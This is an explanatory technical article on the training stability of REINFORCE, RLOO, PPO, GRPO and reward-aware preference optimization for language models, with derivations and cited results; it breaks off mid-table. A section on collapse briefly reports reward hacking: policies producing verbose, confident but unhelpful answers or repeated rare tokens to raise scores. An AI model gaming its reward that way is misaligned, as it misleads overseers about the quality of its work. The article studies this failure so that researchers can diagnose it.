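# The stability of REINFORCE-style policy gradient training for large language models

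## How REINFORCE and its leave-one-out version train a language model

REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992, trains a system by scoring its actions and making high-scoring ones more likely. Its leave-one-out version, RLOO, has the system attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the others' scores. Developers use both to refine large language models that have already been trained on large amounts of text. Both need less memory and less code than the better-known Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). But the score can rise for hundreds of training steps and then fall permanently within a few dozen. Explanations of these failures involve particular terms in the training objective and the update rule.

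### The objective

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual setting, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. First, a pretrained model learns to follow instructions by imitating written examples (supervised fine-tuning). Next, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Finally, the fine-tuned model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model's weights. Where a program can check the answer, for example by verifying a sum or running a unit test, developers often use the program's result instead of a reward model, which they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The update rules are the same, and much of the recent evidence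 on instability comes from this second setting.

The model under training is the policy, written π. It is a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A frozen copy of the model from before this stage serves as the reference policy, π_ref. Training then tries to

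maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, the average E runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes, and β is a positive number that the developer picks. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference are identical, and it has no upper limit. It also depends on which of the two comes first. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the policy comes first, the penalty is large if the policy puts substantial probability on text that the reference finds very unlikely. The penalty is mild if the policy only stops producing some of the text the reference would have produced.

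The penalty is there because a reward model is only a rough guide. Ahmadian and colleagues note that optimising the reward without it makes the model's text less coherent. With verifiable rewards the case is weaker, and Lambert reports that many reasoning runs switch the penalty off. Where developers keep it, they usually estimate it from the sampled responses. The difference log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), averaged over the policy's own responses, is exactly the KL divergence, so the penalty can go straight into the reward:

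R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The objective has a known solution. Among all possible distributions, the best one is

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for r and put the result back into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on the policy, so the best choice is to make the second one zero, which means π = π⋆.

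The optimum is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by one point, the optimum makes the better one about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. Any response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability. For any positive β, this optimum is unique and well defined, so a policy whose reward falls to zero has failed to reach it because of a problem in the training steps.

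### The gradient

To take a step, the algorithm needs the direction in which a small change to the weights θ raises the expected reward J = Σ_y π(y|x) R(x, y). Nobody can add up all possible responses. But calculus gives ∇π = π · ∇log π, and therefore

∇J = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) · R(x, y) = Σ_y π(y|x) · R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

The last expression is an average over the policy's own responses, so REINFORCE estimates it from a few samples. The factor ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in weight space that makes response y more likely, and R scales the step in that direction. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so R multiplies the gradient of every token. A bad sentence in a good answer therefore gets the same credit as the rest.

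There is a small gap in this derivation. R itself contains π, through the KL term, so it also changes with the weights. Differentiating it adds −β · E[∇log π], and that average is zero:

E[∇log π(y|x)] = Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

Probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and software can therefore treat R as a plain number. *RLOO Trainer*, from the AI company Hugging Face, describes a trainer that does this by computing the penalty without tracking gradients and subtracting it from the score.

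The same identity allows us to subtract a baseline b from the reward. If b does not depend on the response, then E[b · ∇log π] = b · 0 = 0, so replacing R with R − b changes the noise in the gradient but not its expected value. Suppose every response to some prompt scores between 100 and 101. Without a baseline, training strongly pushes up the probability of every sampled response, and only a very large sample would show which responses are better. With a baseline of 100.5, training raises the probability of responses that score above 100.5 and lowers the probability of those that score below it. The difference R − b is called the advantage. Ahmadian and colleagues describe a simple choice of b, the running mean of all rewards so far, which goes back to Williams.

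All this holds when the samples are on-policy, meaning that the policy being updated generated them. If a different model μ generated them, the average becomes Σ_y μ(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x), which need not be zero. The baseline then affects the direction of the expected update as well as its noise. Lambert writes that keeping large systems exactly on-policy slows training a great deal and is technically impossible, so most published results come from slightly off-policy samples.

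### Leaving one out

A running mean ignores the fact that some prompts are harder than others. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, proposed drawing several samples for the same input and letting them serve as baselines for one another. The formula is older: Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement*, credit it to Mnih and Rezende (2016). For K responses to one prompt with rewards r_1 to r_K, KL penalty included, the advantage of response i is

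A_i = r_i − (1/(K−1)) · Σ_{j≠i} r_j

The update then follows the average of A_i · ∇log π(y_i|x) over the K responses. The estimate remains unbiased because each response's baseline excludes its own reward and so does not depend on that response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent form that is easier to code, which subtracts the mean of all K rewards from each response's reward and multiplies the difference by K/(K−1).

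If four responses have rewards 3, 1, 0 and 0, the average of the other three rewards is 1/3 for the first response, 1 for the second, and 4/3 for each of the last two. Subtracting these averages from the rewards gives advantages of 2.67, 0, −1.33 and −1.33. The update makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely. The second contributes nothing, although its reward is higher than two of the other three.

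The advantages in a group always sum to zero. With two responses per prompt, the setting that Chittepu and colleagues used, the advantages are the difference between the two rewards and its negative. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient. The size of the advantages has no limit, so one outlier reward can dominate a group. If the 3 in the example were 30, the first advantage would be 29.67, and the second would fall from 0 to −9 even though the second response's own reward is unchanged.

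RLOO treats the whole response as one action with one score, while PPO treats each token as an action and needs an extra network to estimate the value of unfinished text. In *REINFORCE*, Wolfe counts three models in memory for REINFORCE and four for PPO. He also cites Hugging Face tests in which RLOO used 50 to 70 percent less memory than PPO and ran two to three times faster.

### What PPO and GRPO add

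PPO trains a fourth network, called the value model or critic, to predict the future reward at each token, and uses this prediction as the baseline. It also takes several update steps on each batch of responses, so from the second step on, the policy differs from the one that generated the batch.

To correct for this, PPO multiplies each advantage by the importance ratio ρ, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy, the version that produced it. For a fresh batch ρ is 1, and it drifts from there. PPO then clips the ratio by maximising

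min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

where clip holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20 percent, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once its probability has fallen by 20 percent. The clip acts only on tokens that have already moved the intended way. A poorly scored token that has become twice as likely still receives its full downward push. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model hardly needs these safeguards.

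Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but does not use a critic. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the four advantages become 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. If the reward of 3 were 30, the largest advantage would still be only 1.73. GRPO also usually adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, with its own gradient.

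In practice, these methods overlap. Hugging Face's RLOO trainer includes a PPO-style clip on the ratio of the whole response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. At the default of one update per batch, the ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. With more updates per batch, the ratio can move away from 1 far enough to be clipped. Readers therefore can't tell from the name RLOO alone how much protection a run had against large policy changes.

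### Two divergences, two meanings

Reports of training runs use two KL divergences that are easy to confuse. The KL to the reference compares the policy with the frozen starting model and measures total drift since training began. The KL to the sampling policy compares the policy with the model that generated the current batch and measures how stale that batch is. Either can be large while the other is small. A strictly on-policy run can drift far from the reference with no staleness, and a run in its first minutes can have a badly outdated sampler with almost no drift.

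The second quantity can be nonzero even when the weights are identical. Large systems generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and Lambert explains that the two produce slightly different token probabilities because their numerical precision and low-level code differ.

The KL to the reference measures total drift only if the reference stays fixed. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model in five successive rounds and measuring the KL in each round from the previous round's model. The final value fell from 0.310 in the first round to 0.066 in the fourth, which shows that each round moved the model less than the last but doesn't measure its total drift from the original model. Hugging Face's trainer logs the KL to the reference only when β is not zero, so a run without the penalty has no record of this drift.

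### Signs of an unstable run

Engineers mainly watch the reward, the KL, the norm (overall size) of the gradient, the response length, and the entropy. Entropy, −Σ p · log p, measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many tokens have similar probabilities.

YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) offer a working definition of collapse in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*. A run collapses at a given step if the reward falls below half its value there within the next 50 steps and stays below that level for at least 10 in a row. By this test, their GRPO-style runs on two small models collapsed at steps between about 160 and 600, each time with a sharp rise in entropy. They had picked settings that were prone to collapse, so these runs don't show how common collapse is. When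 they discarded the token updates that a formula predicted would raise entropy, all four combinations of model and dataset stayed stable for as long as the runs lasted. When they also discarded the updates predicted to lower entropy, collapse came sooner than with no filter. Entropy growth therefore appears to have helped cause the collapses in those runs.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) gives the figures for one failed run, a coding agent built on a 30-billion-parameter model, over 29 logged steps:

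| Quantity | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.351 | 0.050 |
| Reward on held-out tasks | 0.230 | 0.014 |
| Response length (tokens) | 12,170 | 2,276 |
| KL term of the loss | 0.0046 | 0.130 |
| Gradient norm | 0.31 | 0.034 |

Between steps 17 and 25, the agent went from nine turns of work per task to one. Every attempt then failed in nearly every group, so the advantages were at or near zero and the KL penalty dominated the update. The gradient norm was the least useful of the five quantities here. Its first and last values were far apart, but it fluctuated so much in between that a trend test detected no trend.

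In the fifth round of the *Deep Research as Rubric* project, the clearest signal was a fall in the gradient norm, which few would look for. The policy began to write near-identical responses to each prompt, so all advantages vanished and the gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to 0.003. The KL had risen sharply to 0.742, but the penalty then brought it down to 0.055, the lowest final value of all five rounds. Judged by final KL alone, this round would have looked the healthiest. The project used GRPO, whose KL penalty has its own gradient. Under RLOO, where the penalty is part of the reward, identical responses would also have identical penalties, so even the penalty's pull toward the reference would disappear.

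No single metric is enough, and the direction of change is an unreliable guide, because a gradient can explode or vanish and entropy can fall before it rises sharply. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to failed runs, lists "entropy collapses, then explodes" as one symptom and advises checking the spread of rewards and the response length alongside entropy. A sixth metric, the gap between the probabilities from the sampling software and those from the training software, may give earlier warning. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports that this gap is often the first metric to become abnormal. In the *LEGO-RL* run, however, agreement between the two sets of probabilities dropped below 0.95 only at step 21, four steps after learning had stopped, though a stricter threshold might have detected the problem sooner.

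### Collapse and reward hacking

A run can also fail while its reward rises. In reward hacking, or over-optimization, the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly but people do not value. Lambert mentions verbose, confident but unhelpful answers, and rare tokens that happen to raise the score when repeated. Verma describes a run whose reward rose for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell.

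The closed-form optimum π⋆ shows how reward hacking differs from collapse. If the reward r is flawed, π⋆ is flawed too, and a smoother optimiser only reaches it more reliably. The remedies are a better reward, a larger β or an earlier stop. In a collapse, the policy moves away from π⋆ and even the training reward falls, so the size and direction of the updates are the first things to check. Scores on held-out tasks can distinguish the two failures only if they are measured independently of the training reward. Such scores diverge from the training reward in reward hacking but fall along with it in a collapse like that of *LEGO-RL*.

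A policy can collapse after a period in which its internal reward rises while its scores on outside tests fall. In the *Deep Research as Rubric* project, the average internal reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 over the first four rounds, but scores on outside tests fell after the second round. In the fifth round the policy collapsed, and the internal reward dropped to 0.19.

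## The 2024 experiments that dropped PPO's safeguards, and the noise that remains

PPO's critic and clipping come from research on agents that start with random weights, where a single bad update can ruin a run. Language models are already fluent when reinforcement learning begins. In 2024 Ahmadian and colleagues argued that this makes both safeguards unnecessary, and that plain REINFORCE and RLOO work better without them. Their experiments show that training without clipping is stable under certain conditions, but many later runs took place under different ones.

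### The case for a simpler algorithm

Because REINFORCE estimates each update from a handful of samples, two batches from the same policy can give quite different updates. Several earlier studies had found that this noise made REINFORCE fail on language tasks, where the policy chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that those studies started from random or weakly trained models, whereas a fine-tuned model has few plausible choices at each step. After the first token of a response, their fine-tuned Llama model put about 60 percent of the probability on the most likely next token and more than 90 percent on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They conclude that noisy updates large enough to damage the model are unlikely, so reducing the noise is not worth the added bias.

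This bias comes from the critic. PPO's λ setting controls how much the advantages rely on the critic's predictions. At λ = 0, the advantages depend almost entirely on those predictions, which keeps noise low but passes on the critic's errors. At λ = 1, they use the reward the response received, and the critic serves only as a baseline. In PPO runs on Llama-7B, the noisiest setting, λ = 1, gave the highest reward, and the reward fell at each lower value tested (0.95, 0.5 and 0).

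They then tested the clip, which was active less than 5 percent of the time on average across all their models and datasets. When they removed it, and then the importance ratio as well, the reward curves were, if anything, slightly higher.

### Win rates and robustness tests

The main comparison used two models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B, and two datasets, TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH). RLOO drew two or four responses per prompt. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' outputs on held-out prompts with reference responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

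| Method | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Llama) | HH (Pythia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses | 77.9 | 64.1 | 43.7 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | 74.2 | 62.2 | 47.6 |
| RAFT, 4 responses | 73.2 | 63.3 | 42.1 |
| RAFT, 2 responses | 72.1 | 58.4 | 37.7 |
| REINFORCE, running-mean baseline | 70.7 | 55.3 | 37.9 |
| Token-level policy gradient, no clip | 70.4 | 52.3 | 36.4 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 32.0 | 29.2 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 61.9 | 39.0 |

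RAFT fine-tunes the model on only the best-scoring response to each prompt. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reward model.

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. The 32-point gap probably reflects one poor PPO run more than a general weakness of PPO. The PPO-trained Llama model averaged 16.5 tokens per answer, against 60.6 for RLOO, and a judge choosing the more helpful answer will seldom pick a one-line reply. Ahmadian and colleagues also tried only two learning rates for PPO, against three for RLOO. Doubling the number of responses from two to four helped RLOO in two settings and hurt it in the third, so it is unclear whether gradient noise limited these runs.

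Both robustness tests compare RLOO with RAFT, not with PPO. One trained Pythia on HH with the KL coefficient β varied from 0.1 to 1, so it did not test training without a KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the two methods ended equally far from the reference policy, and RLOO had the higher reward. At larger values, RAFT had lower reward than RLOO and drifted further from the reference policy.

In the other test, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 to the reward model's scores. RLOO lost much less reward than RAFT at the two higher noise levels. The derivation of the baseline shows why RLOO tolerates noise that is independent of the response. Such noise acts like a random baseline, which makes the gradient noisier but leaves its expected value unchanged. RAFT trains on the top-ranked response, so noise can change which response it learns from. The test covers only random errors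 in the reward, not systematic ones that a policy can learn to exploit, and the paper lists over-optimization of the reward model among the topics left unstudied.

### How noisy a leave-one-out update is

Suppose the rewards for one prompt are independent with variance σ². The advantage of a response is its own reward minus the mean of k − 1 others, so the two variances add:

Var(A_i) = σ² + σ²/(k−1) = σ² · k/(k−1)

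This is 2σ² for two responses, 1.33σ² for four and 1.14σ² for eight. A perfect baseline, the true mean reward for the prompt, would give σ². If rewards are roughly independent of the gradients they multiply, the same factor applies to the average over the group, so k responses with leave-one-out baselines give an update as noisy as k − 1 responses with a perfect baseline. Estimating the baseline therefore wastes the equivalent of one response, which is half of the samples at k = 2 and an eighth at k = 8.

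The advantage multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability, which is a sum over tokens, S = g_1 + … + g_T. Its expected squared norm is

E‖S‖² = Σ_t E‖g_t‖² + 2 · Σ_{t<u} E[g_t · g_u]

Every term in the second sum is zero. Once the text before token u is fixed, g_t is fixed too, and g_u averages to zero, as any gradient of a log-probability does. That leaves one positive term per token, so the squared norm grows in proportion to length if the average contribution per token doesn't change with length.

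The concentration of probability makes each term only modestly smaller. A token's expected squared gradient with respect to the network's raw output scores is 1 − Σp², where the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is almost exactly 1 for a uniform choice among 32,000 tokens. With 60 percent of the probability on the top token, it falls by a third to a half, to between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on how the rest is spread. The coding agent in the *LEGO-RL* run began with responses of 12,170 tokens, about 200 times the length of the RLOO-trained Llama model's answers. That difference in length can easily outweigh this reduction, unless nearly all of the extra tokens are close to certain.

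Measurements in *VL Norm* (2025) agree with the algebra. The variance of the gradient in the attention matrices of a model's last layer rose roughly in proportion to response length. Responses usually get longer during reasoning training, so the noise grows too. GRPO counters this by dividing each response's gradient by its length, and a variant called DAPO divides by the total length of the batch. The RLOO formula in the 2024 experiments does neither. However, dividing by each response's own length gives more weight to tokens in short responses, and the update no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward.

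When the loss averages over tokens, response length alone does not determine how noisy the update is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies training with coin-flip rewards, where the expected gradient is zero, so every update is noise. For responses of fixed length n, the covariance of the gradient is proportional to Cov(S)/n². If Cov(S) grows linearly with n, the noise falls as responses get longer. When lengths vary, no such simple rule applies, because a response's length and its gradient can depend on each other.

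The KL penalty brings in noise of its own. RLOO puts it inside the reward, R = r − β·L with L = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), so

Var(R) = Var(r) + β² · Var(L) − 2β · Cov(r, L)

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so L is zero and the penalty adds nothing. Later, L varies between responses, and it can vary more when responses are long because it is a sum over tokens. With β = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10 in L, the β² term adds 1 to the variance of the reward. The covariance term can cancel this. If the policy has drifted only toward high-reward responses, L is large where r is large. At the optimum π⋆, the penalty exactly cancels the variation in r, so R is the same for every response and all advantages are zero. The penalty therefore adds the most noise when the policy has drifted in ways unrelated to reward.

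### Attempts to reduce the noise

A better baseline can remove only the excess over σ². Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, mix the leave-one-out mean for a prompt with the mean reward of the other prompts in the batch:

b = (1 − λ) · (mean of the prompt's other responses) + λ · (mean of the other prompts)

This λ is unrelated to PPO's. For a large batch, its best value is v/(v + s), where v = σ²/(k−1) is the variance of the prompt's own mean and s measures how much the true mean rewards differ between prompts. The batch mean should get most of the weight if prompts are about equally hard, and the prompt's own mean should get most of it if they differ a lot or k is large. The baseline still excludes the response's own reward, so the gradient stays unbiased.

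To see how much this can help, suppose answers are right or wrong and prompts have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The formula then gives these advantage variances, in units of the average σ²:

| Responses per prompt | Leave-one-out | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 1.14 | 1.11 |

Zeng and colleagues measured reductions in gradient variance, relative to RLOO, of 11.2, 17.4, 31.6 and 67.1 percent in four experiments. The largest reduction is hard to explain by a better baseline alone, since even a perfect one would cut the advantage variance by only half at two responses per prompt and by a quarter at four. The measurements come from separate training runs, so the policies differed, and a policy that answers more consistently has a smaller σ² regardless of the baseline.

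The gains were modest. On grade-school maths problems, averaged over five random seeds, the shrinkage baseline beat the most accurate of five alternatives by 0.4 points with two responses per prompt, 0.9 with four and 0.6 with eight. In the one human-feedback experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a win rate of 56.7 percent on the Arena-Hard benchmark with the shrinkage baseline, compared with 55.3 percent with RLOO.

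*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (SPO; Xu and Ding, 2025) draws one response per prompt instead of a group. It uses a running estimate of the policy's success rate on that prompt as the baseline. The estimate discounts old results faster when the policy has changed more since it last answered the prompt, and it covers roughly the last 8 to 25 attempts. SPO then rescales the advantages using the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch.

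In Xu and Ding's runs on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the running estimate cut the variance of the learning signal by nearly half compared with raw rewards. GRPO's advantages varied even more than the raw rewards, but that comparison leaves out groups with identical rewards, so the remaining groups necessarily have a large spread. A stronger finding is that between 60 and more than 80 percent of GRPO's samples were in the excluded groups, where every answer was right or every answer was wrong. Such groups contribute nothing under either GRPO or RLOO. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, a majority vote among 32 answers was 63.8 percent accurate with SPO and 60.4 percent with GRPO, while the accuracy of single answers barely differed, at 56.0 and 55.7 percent. When Xu and Ding removed the baseline and kept the batch-wide rescaling, performance dropped sharply, so rescaling cannot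 replace a baseline that accounts for each prompt's difficulty.

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) centers on rescaling advantages across the whole batch. Hu, Liu and colleagues prove that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each small group is biased, and they warn that advantages explode when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. In fact a GRPO advantage cannot exceed √(k−1) for k responses, or 1.73 for four, but the division does inflate trivial differences. In a group of two, responses that score 0.50 and 0.51 get advantages of −1 and 1, just as if they had scored 0 and 1. This criticism does not apply to RLOO, which gives them advantages of −0.01 and 0.01.

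The basic version of REINFORCE++ takes one response per prompt and subtracts the batch mean. In the example with evenly spread success rates, this gives an advantage variance of 1.5σ² before rescaling, between RLOO's 2σ² with two responses per prompt and 1.33σ² with four. On an Arena-Hard chat benchmark, Hu and colleagues report a score of 46.7 for this version, against 46.8 for GRPO and 44.6 for RLOO, both with four responses per prompt. The KL to the reference model rose more slowly than under GRPO, but GRPO also handles the KL penalty differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rescaling. For mathematics with software tools, they used a version that subtracts the group mean and then rescales over the batch. It averaged 24.1 percent on five benchmarks, against 22.6 for GRPO and 21.9 for PPO.

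### When the rewards barely differ

Too little variance in the rewards causes a different failure. The gradient of the expected reward is the covariance between the reward and S, so its size has an upper limit:

‖∇E[r]‖ ≤ σ · √(E‖S‖²)

If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, σ and the gradient are both close to zero, even though the reward model may rank every pair of responses correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the gradient also cannot grow quickly. Their lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles it. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

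They tested the prediction with RLOO on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A large reward model stood in for human judgment, and they trained five smaller reward models to imitate it. These correctly ranked 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own responses, and their reward variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth reward function kept the stand-in's ranking but squeezed the scores together, which gave it perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. The policy trained on it improved significantly more slowly, even when measured by the stand-in's scores. Over the first epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward and 0.83 with the gain in the stand-in's score. The advantage did not always last, since with enough training on an imperfect reward model, the stand-in's score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

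In this failure, training stalls rather than collapses. Under RLOO, the sampling noise from the reward shrinks with σ, so small rewards alone do not make the updates erratic. The KL term does not shrink with them, and it can make up most of the update once the rewards are nearly equal. Engineers who want to lower the variance of the gradient therefore need to use a better baseline or more samples rather than make the rewards more similar.

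### Which 2024 premises need fresh samples and short runs

The finding that clipping is rarely active depends on fresh samples. Ahmadian and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth and took two gradient steps per batch. On the first step the importance ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. If the reported average of just under 5 percent covers both steps, clipping could be active nearly 10 percent of the time on the second. Xu and Ding take eight steps per batch, so the ratio can move much further from 1. Stale samples also undermine the case for RLOO, because its baseline then begins to affect the expected direction of the update.

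The claim that noise is harmless depends on short responses as well as a good starting model. Average response lengths in the 2024 dialogue experiments ranged from 16 to 104 tokens, while Xu and Ding allow up to 16,384. The probabilities that support the claim were also measured on the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning, whereas entropy rose sharply in the collapses that YSS and colleagues recorded. Each token's gradient tends to be larger when the probability is more spread out, which adds noise when the run is already unstable.

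The runs were also short. The Pythia models trained for 600 steps on TL;DR and 393 on HH, and Ahmadian and colleagues plot only about 100 steps for Llama. The collapses that YSS and colleagues provoked came between steps 160 and 600, so the Pythia runs were long enough to rule out some early failures under their own mild settings, but the Llama run was not. The win rates come from the checkpoint with the highest test reward, so a decline after that point would not have lowered them. A later comparison by NVIDIA researchers includes an RLOO run that crashed.

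Later work supports dropping the critic more than dropping the clip. SPO, REINFORCE++ and the shrinkage baselines all work without a critic, but their main experiments keep PPO's clip. In the tool-use experiments of Hu and colleagues, both critic-free methods beat PPO.

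## The NVIDIA comparison in which RLOO crashed and a bounded update did not

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained the same language models with RLOO and with a closely related method whose update coefficient never exceeds 1 in absolute value. Several RLOO runs crashed partway through training, and none of the runs with the other method did. The paper derives both methods from one formula, so the comparison comes closer than most to changing a single part of the update, but it does not establish whether the bound prevented the crashes.

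### Treating the policy as a reward model

The framework, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), starts from the closed-form optimum π⋆. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Replacing π⋆ with the current policy π turns the right-hand side into the policy's implicit reward, the reward for which π would already be optimal. A response's implicit reward rises by β each time its probability grows by a factor of e. Training then resembles regression. The policy generates K responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to bring the implicit rewards closer to the scores.

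Z(x) can't be computed because it sums over all possible responses, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of any comparison between them. DPO relies on this too, but learns only which of two responses is better. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) introduced RPO, which also fits the size of the reward gap. According to the report, this prevents overfitting. That version used fixed pairs of responses. Sun and colleagues extended it to larger groups of responses that the policy generates during training, and to several ways of measuring the mismatch between implicit rewards and scores.

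### A squared distance gives RLOO

For response k, let a_k = β · log( π(y_k|x) / π_ref(y_k|x) ) be the implicit reward without the Z term, and let b_k be the reward model's score. From each number, subtract the mean of the other K − 1 numbers of its kind, and call the results â_k and b̂_k. This is the leave-one-out baseline again, and it removes Z. The squared distance is

D = ½ · Σ_k (â_k − b̂_k)²

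Its derivative takes some care, because a_k also appears in the means that the other responses use. It is easier in the equivalent form with the full group mean and the factor K/(K−1). With d_k = a_k − b_k and d̄ for the mean of all the d's,

D = ½ · (K/(K−1))² · Σ_k (d_k − d̄)²

∂D/∂a_k = (K/(K−1))² · (d_k − d̄) = K/(K−1) · (â_k − b̂_k)

The gradient of a_k with respect to the weights is β · ∇log π(y_k|x), so gradient descent moves the weights along

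−∇D = β · K/(K−1) · Σ_k (b̂_k − â_k) · ∇log π(y_k|x)

The bracket is the response's score minus its KL penalty, less the average of the same quantity over the other responses. This is RLOO's advantage with the penalty inside the reward. The only difference is a constant factor, which has almost no effect under Adam, the optimiser that Sun and colleagues used, because Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

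RLOO's update coefficient is therefore a regression error, the amount by which a response's score exceeds what the policy's probabilities imply, relative to the rest of the group. It has no upper limit because neither the score nor the log-ratio has one.

### A KL distance gives a bounded coefficient

The alternative first turns both sets of numbers into probabilities over the K sampled responses, using the softmax function:

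p_k = exp(η·b_k) / Σ_j exp(η·b_j)  and  q_k = exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

Here η is a positive scale for the scores. Adding a constant to every a_j leaves q unchanged, so Z drops out again. The distance is the KL divergence of p from q, which Sun and colleagues call the backward KL, and they name the method RPO-bwd. This divergence covers only the K responses in one group. It is a different quantity from the KL to the reference and the KL to the sampling policy. Written out, it is

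D = Σ_k p_k · log p_k − Σ_k p_k · a_k + log Σ_j exp(a_j)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second contributes −p_k to the derivative with respect to a_k, and the third contributes q_k. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights along

−∇D = β · Σ_k (p_k − q_k) · ∇log π(y_k|x)

The update coefficient is now a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. The coefficients in a group sum to zero, as in RLOO, and their absolute values sum to at most 2.

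Suppose the policy still equals the reference and writes four responses, of which only the first earns a reward. Every log-ratio is zero, so every q_k is 0.25. With η = 1 and the constant factors left out, the coefficients are:

| Reward of the first response (others 0) | RLOO: first, others | RPO-bwd: first, others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1, −0.03 | 0.02, −0.01 |
| 1 | 1, −0.33 | 0.23, −0.08 |
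| 10 | 10, −3.33 | 0.75, −0.25 |
| 100 | 100, −33.33 | 0.75, −0.25 |

When the rewards are close together, the two methods push in nearly the same direction, and RPO-bwd's coefficient is roughly η · (r_k − r̄)/K, where r̄ is the group's mean reward. When one response's reward rises from 10 to 100, RLOO's push grows tenfold, while RPO-bwd's barely changes. This protects against a reward model that mistakenly gives one response an extreme score. It also discards information, because an answer that really is ten times better gets almost no extra push.

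The softmax limits the pull of the KL penalty in the same way. If all four rewards are equal but the first response has an implicit reward 10 points above the others, RLOO's coefficients are −10 for the first response and 3.33 for each of the others, while RPO-bwd's are −0.75 and 0.25. So when a policy has drifted far, the KL penalty pulls it back less strongly under RPO-bwd than under RLOO, relative to the largest push a reward can give.

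The bound applies to the coefficient and leaves the gradient unbounded, so a long response can still produce a large update.

### The runs

To measure how well each algorithm optimises its target, Sun and colleagues used a 340-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They fine-tuned two Llama 3 base models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 100,000 responses from a stronger model, then trained them on prompts from a large collection of chatbot conversations. The RLOO and RPO-bwd runs sampled four new responses per prompt. At 70B, these runs used 64 prompts per step and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and ran for at most 250 steps.

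The same reward model then compared the trained models' outputs with those of the fine-tuned starting models. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that each trained model won. The 8B figures are averages of three runs with 95 percent confidence intervals, and each 70B figure comes from a single run.

| Model and test prompts | RLOO | RPO-bwd |
|---|---|---|
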